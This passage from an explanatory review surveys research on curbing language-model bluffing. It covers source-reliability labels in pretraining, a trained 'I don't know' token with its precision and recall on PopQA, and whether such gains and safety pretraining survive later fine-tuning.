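The names did affect accuracy when the researchers put one in a prompt. The model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when given a trivia site's address, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. This fits the persona explanation, since an address can change what kind of writer the model imitates. But a trivia site's writers nearly always give an answer, so its address might also make the model more likely to bluff on questions it can't answer, which the researchers didn't test.

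Other labels have had mixed results. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), web addresses sped up training, but quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that quality scores help if they are fine-grained enough. Developers already use such labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model pretrained on text labelled by type, language, domain and source to make training more efficient.

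Labels could reduce bluffing by helping a model learn more facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that, in experiments with synthetic data, junk text reduced how much useful knowledge a model could store, and that adding a special marker to the useful text lessened this loss. The model learned on its own which marker went with useful text.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a model learns more from a source that has been right before. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about xyz. Each statement carried one of two meaningless tags, one used only for statements that agreed with the answers and the other only for statements that did not. The researchers then trained the model on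 statements about new aliases, using both tags but no questions. The model later answered questions about these aliases better when the statement had carried the reliable tag.

The effect was small, and the data were artificial. In one test, the model learned statements under a new tag better than those under the reliable one, which the researchers can't explain. When the reliable tag was right only 95% of the time, the model relied more on a false statement with that tag than on a true one with the unreliable tag. A bluff on a generally trustworthy site could mislead a model in the same way.

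*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models show a similar preference when a prompt contains conflicting texts, favouring the more credible source even when they can decline to answer. Such preferences help a model choose between claims it has read, but they don't help it decide what to do when it has read nothing on the subject.

### A token for "I don't know"

People's admissions of ignorance are a poor guide for a model because they reflect gaps in the writer's knowledge. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, instead used the model's own mistakes. They added a special "I don't know" token to its vocabulary and continued pretraining. Whenever the model's most probable next token was wrong, they moved part of the training target from the correct token to the new one. The share they moved was

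$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{P(\text{correct token})}{P(\text{most probable token})}\right)$$

For example, if a text says that Tom Hale was born in Leeds, and the model gives Leeds a probability of 10% and London 40%, λ is 0.375, so the target becomes 62.5% for Leeds and 37.5% for "I don't know". When the model's first choice is right, λ is zero, and an extra penalty discourages the model from using the "I don't know" token.

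For the largest model, Mistral 7B, the researchers used a billion tokens of ordinary text. They then measured precision, the share of attempted answers that were right, and recall, the share of all questions answered correctly. On PopQA, precision rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, while recall fell from 35.5% to 20.5%. Out of 1,000 questions, the original model would get 355 right and 645 wrong. The new one would get 205 right and about 57 wrong, and decline the other 738. That is far fewer wrong answers, but also 42% fewer correct ones. On another trivia set, precision rose from 52.0% to 72.5% with no loss of recall.

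The original model already had much of the information needed to judge when to decline. Rejecting its answers when the probability it assigned to them fell below a set level gave almost the same recall on PopQA as the new token (20.6%), with precision of 64.6%. The new token did better, and it also gives the model an explicit way to decline.

This method addresses missing knowledge more directly than any of the labels do, but its formula measures how far the correct token's probability falls below that of the most probable token, not how uncertain the model is. If a model gives all twelve months nearly equal probability for Tom Hale's birthday, the ratio is close to 1 and λ is close to zero. Training then barely encourages the model to express uncertainty, even though it is highly uncertain about the month. The method should work better when a model favours a wrong answer, such as London.

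The token is also hard to use in longer answers. Ordinary text can continue in many ways, so a model often mispredicts the next word even when it knows the relevant facts. When Cohen and colleagues tested the model on summarization, they ignored the token because it was likely to appear somewhere in a long text. They suggest training the token mainly on names and other factual words.

### Whether the gains survive post-training

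Most of these studies stop before the stage at which a base model becomes an assistant.

| Method | What the researchers measured | Tested after later training? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving pretraining | Factuality | No |
| PretrainRL | Correct answers | No |
| Good and bad tags | Offensive text, personal data, code style | General abilities only |
| Web addresses | General tests, including TruthfulQA | No |
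| "I don't know" token | Precision and recall | No |
| Rewrites, refusals and harm tags | Harmful responses | Yes |

Liu and colleagues applied PretrainRL to a version of Qwen3-4B that had already been post-trained, and its PopQA score rose from 10.7% to 33.2%. This shows that the method can work after post-training, but not that its effects would survive subsequent post-training.

The last row refers to two studies. Maini and colleagues combined rewritten pages, examples of refusals and tags on harmful text, which cut the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4%. Sam and colleagues tested similar models after fine-tuning them as assistants, and again after further fine-tuning on school maths problems, which can weaken refusals. Models that had received the safety material from the start of pretraining, or from 20% of the way through, were the safest after the maths training.

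A habit learned in pretraining can therefore survive later training on something unrelated. Admitting ignorance is harder to preserve, because right-or-wrong rewards favour guessing, so reinforcement learning would tend to remove the "I don't know" token from a model's answers. Researchers could measure how quickly this happens by putting the model made by Cohen and colleagues and the original Mistral 7B through the same post-training, once with right-or-wrong scoring and once with points deducted for wrong answers, and counting the unhedged wrong answers at each stage.
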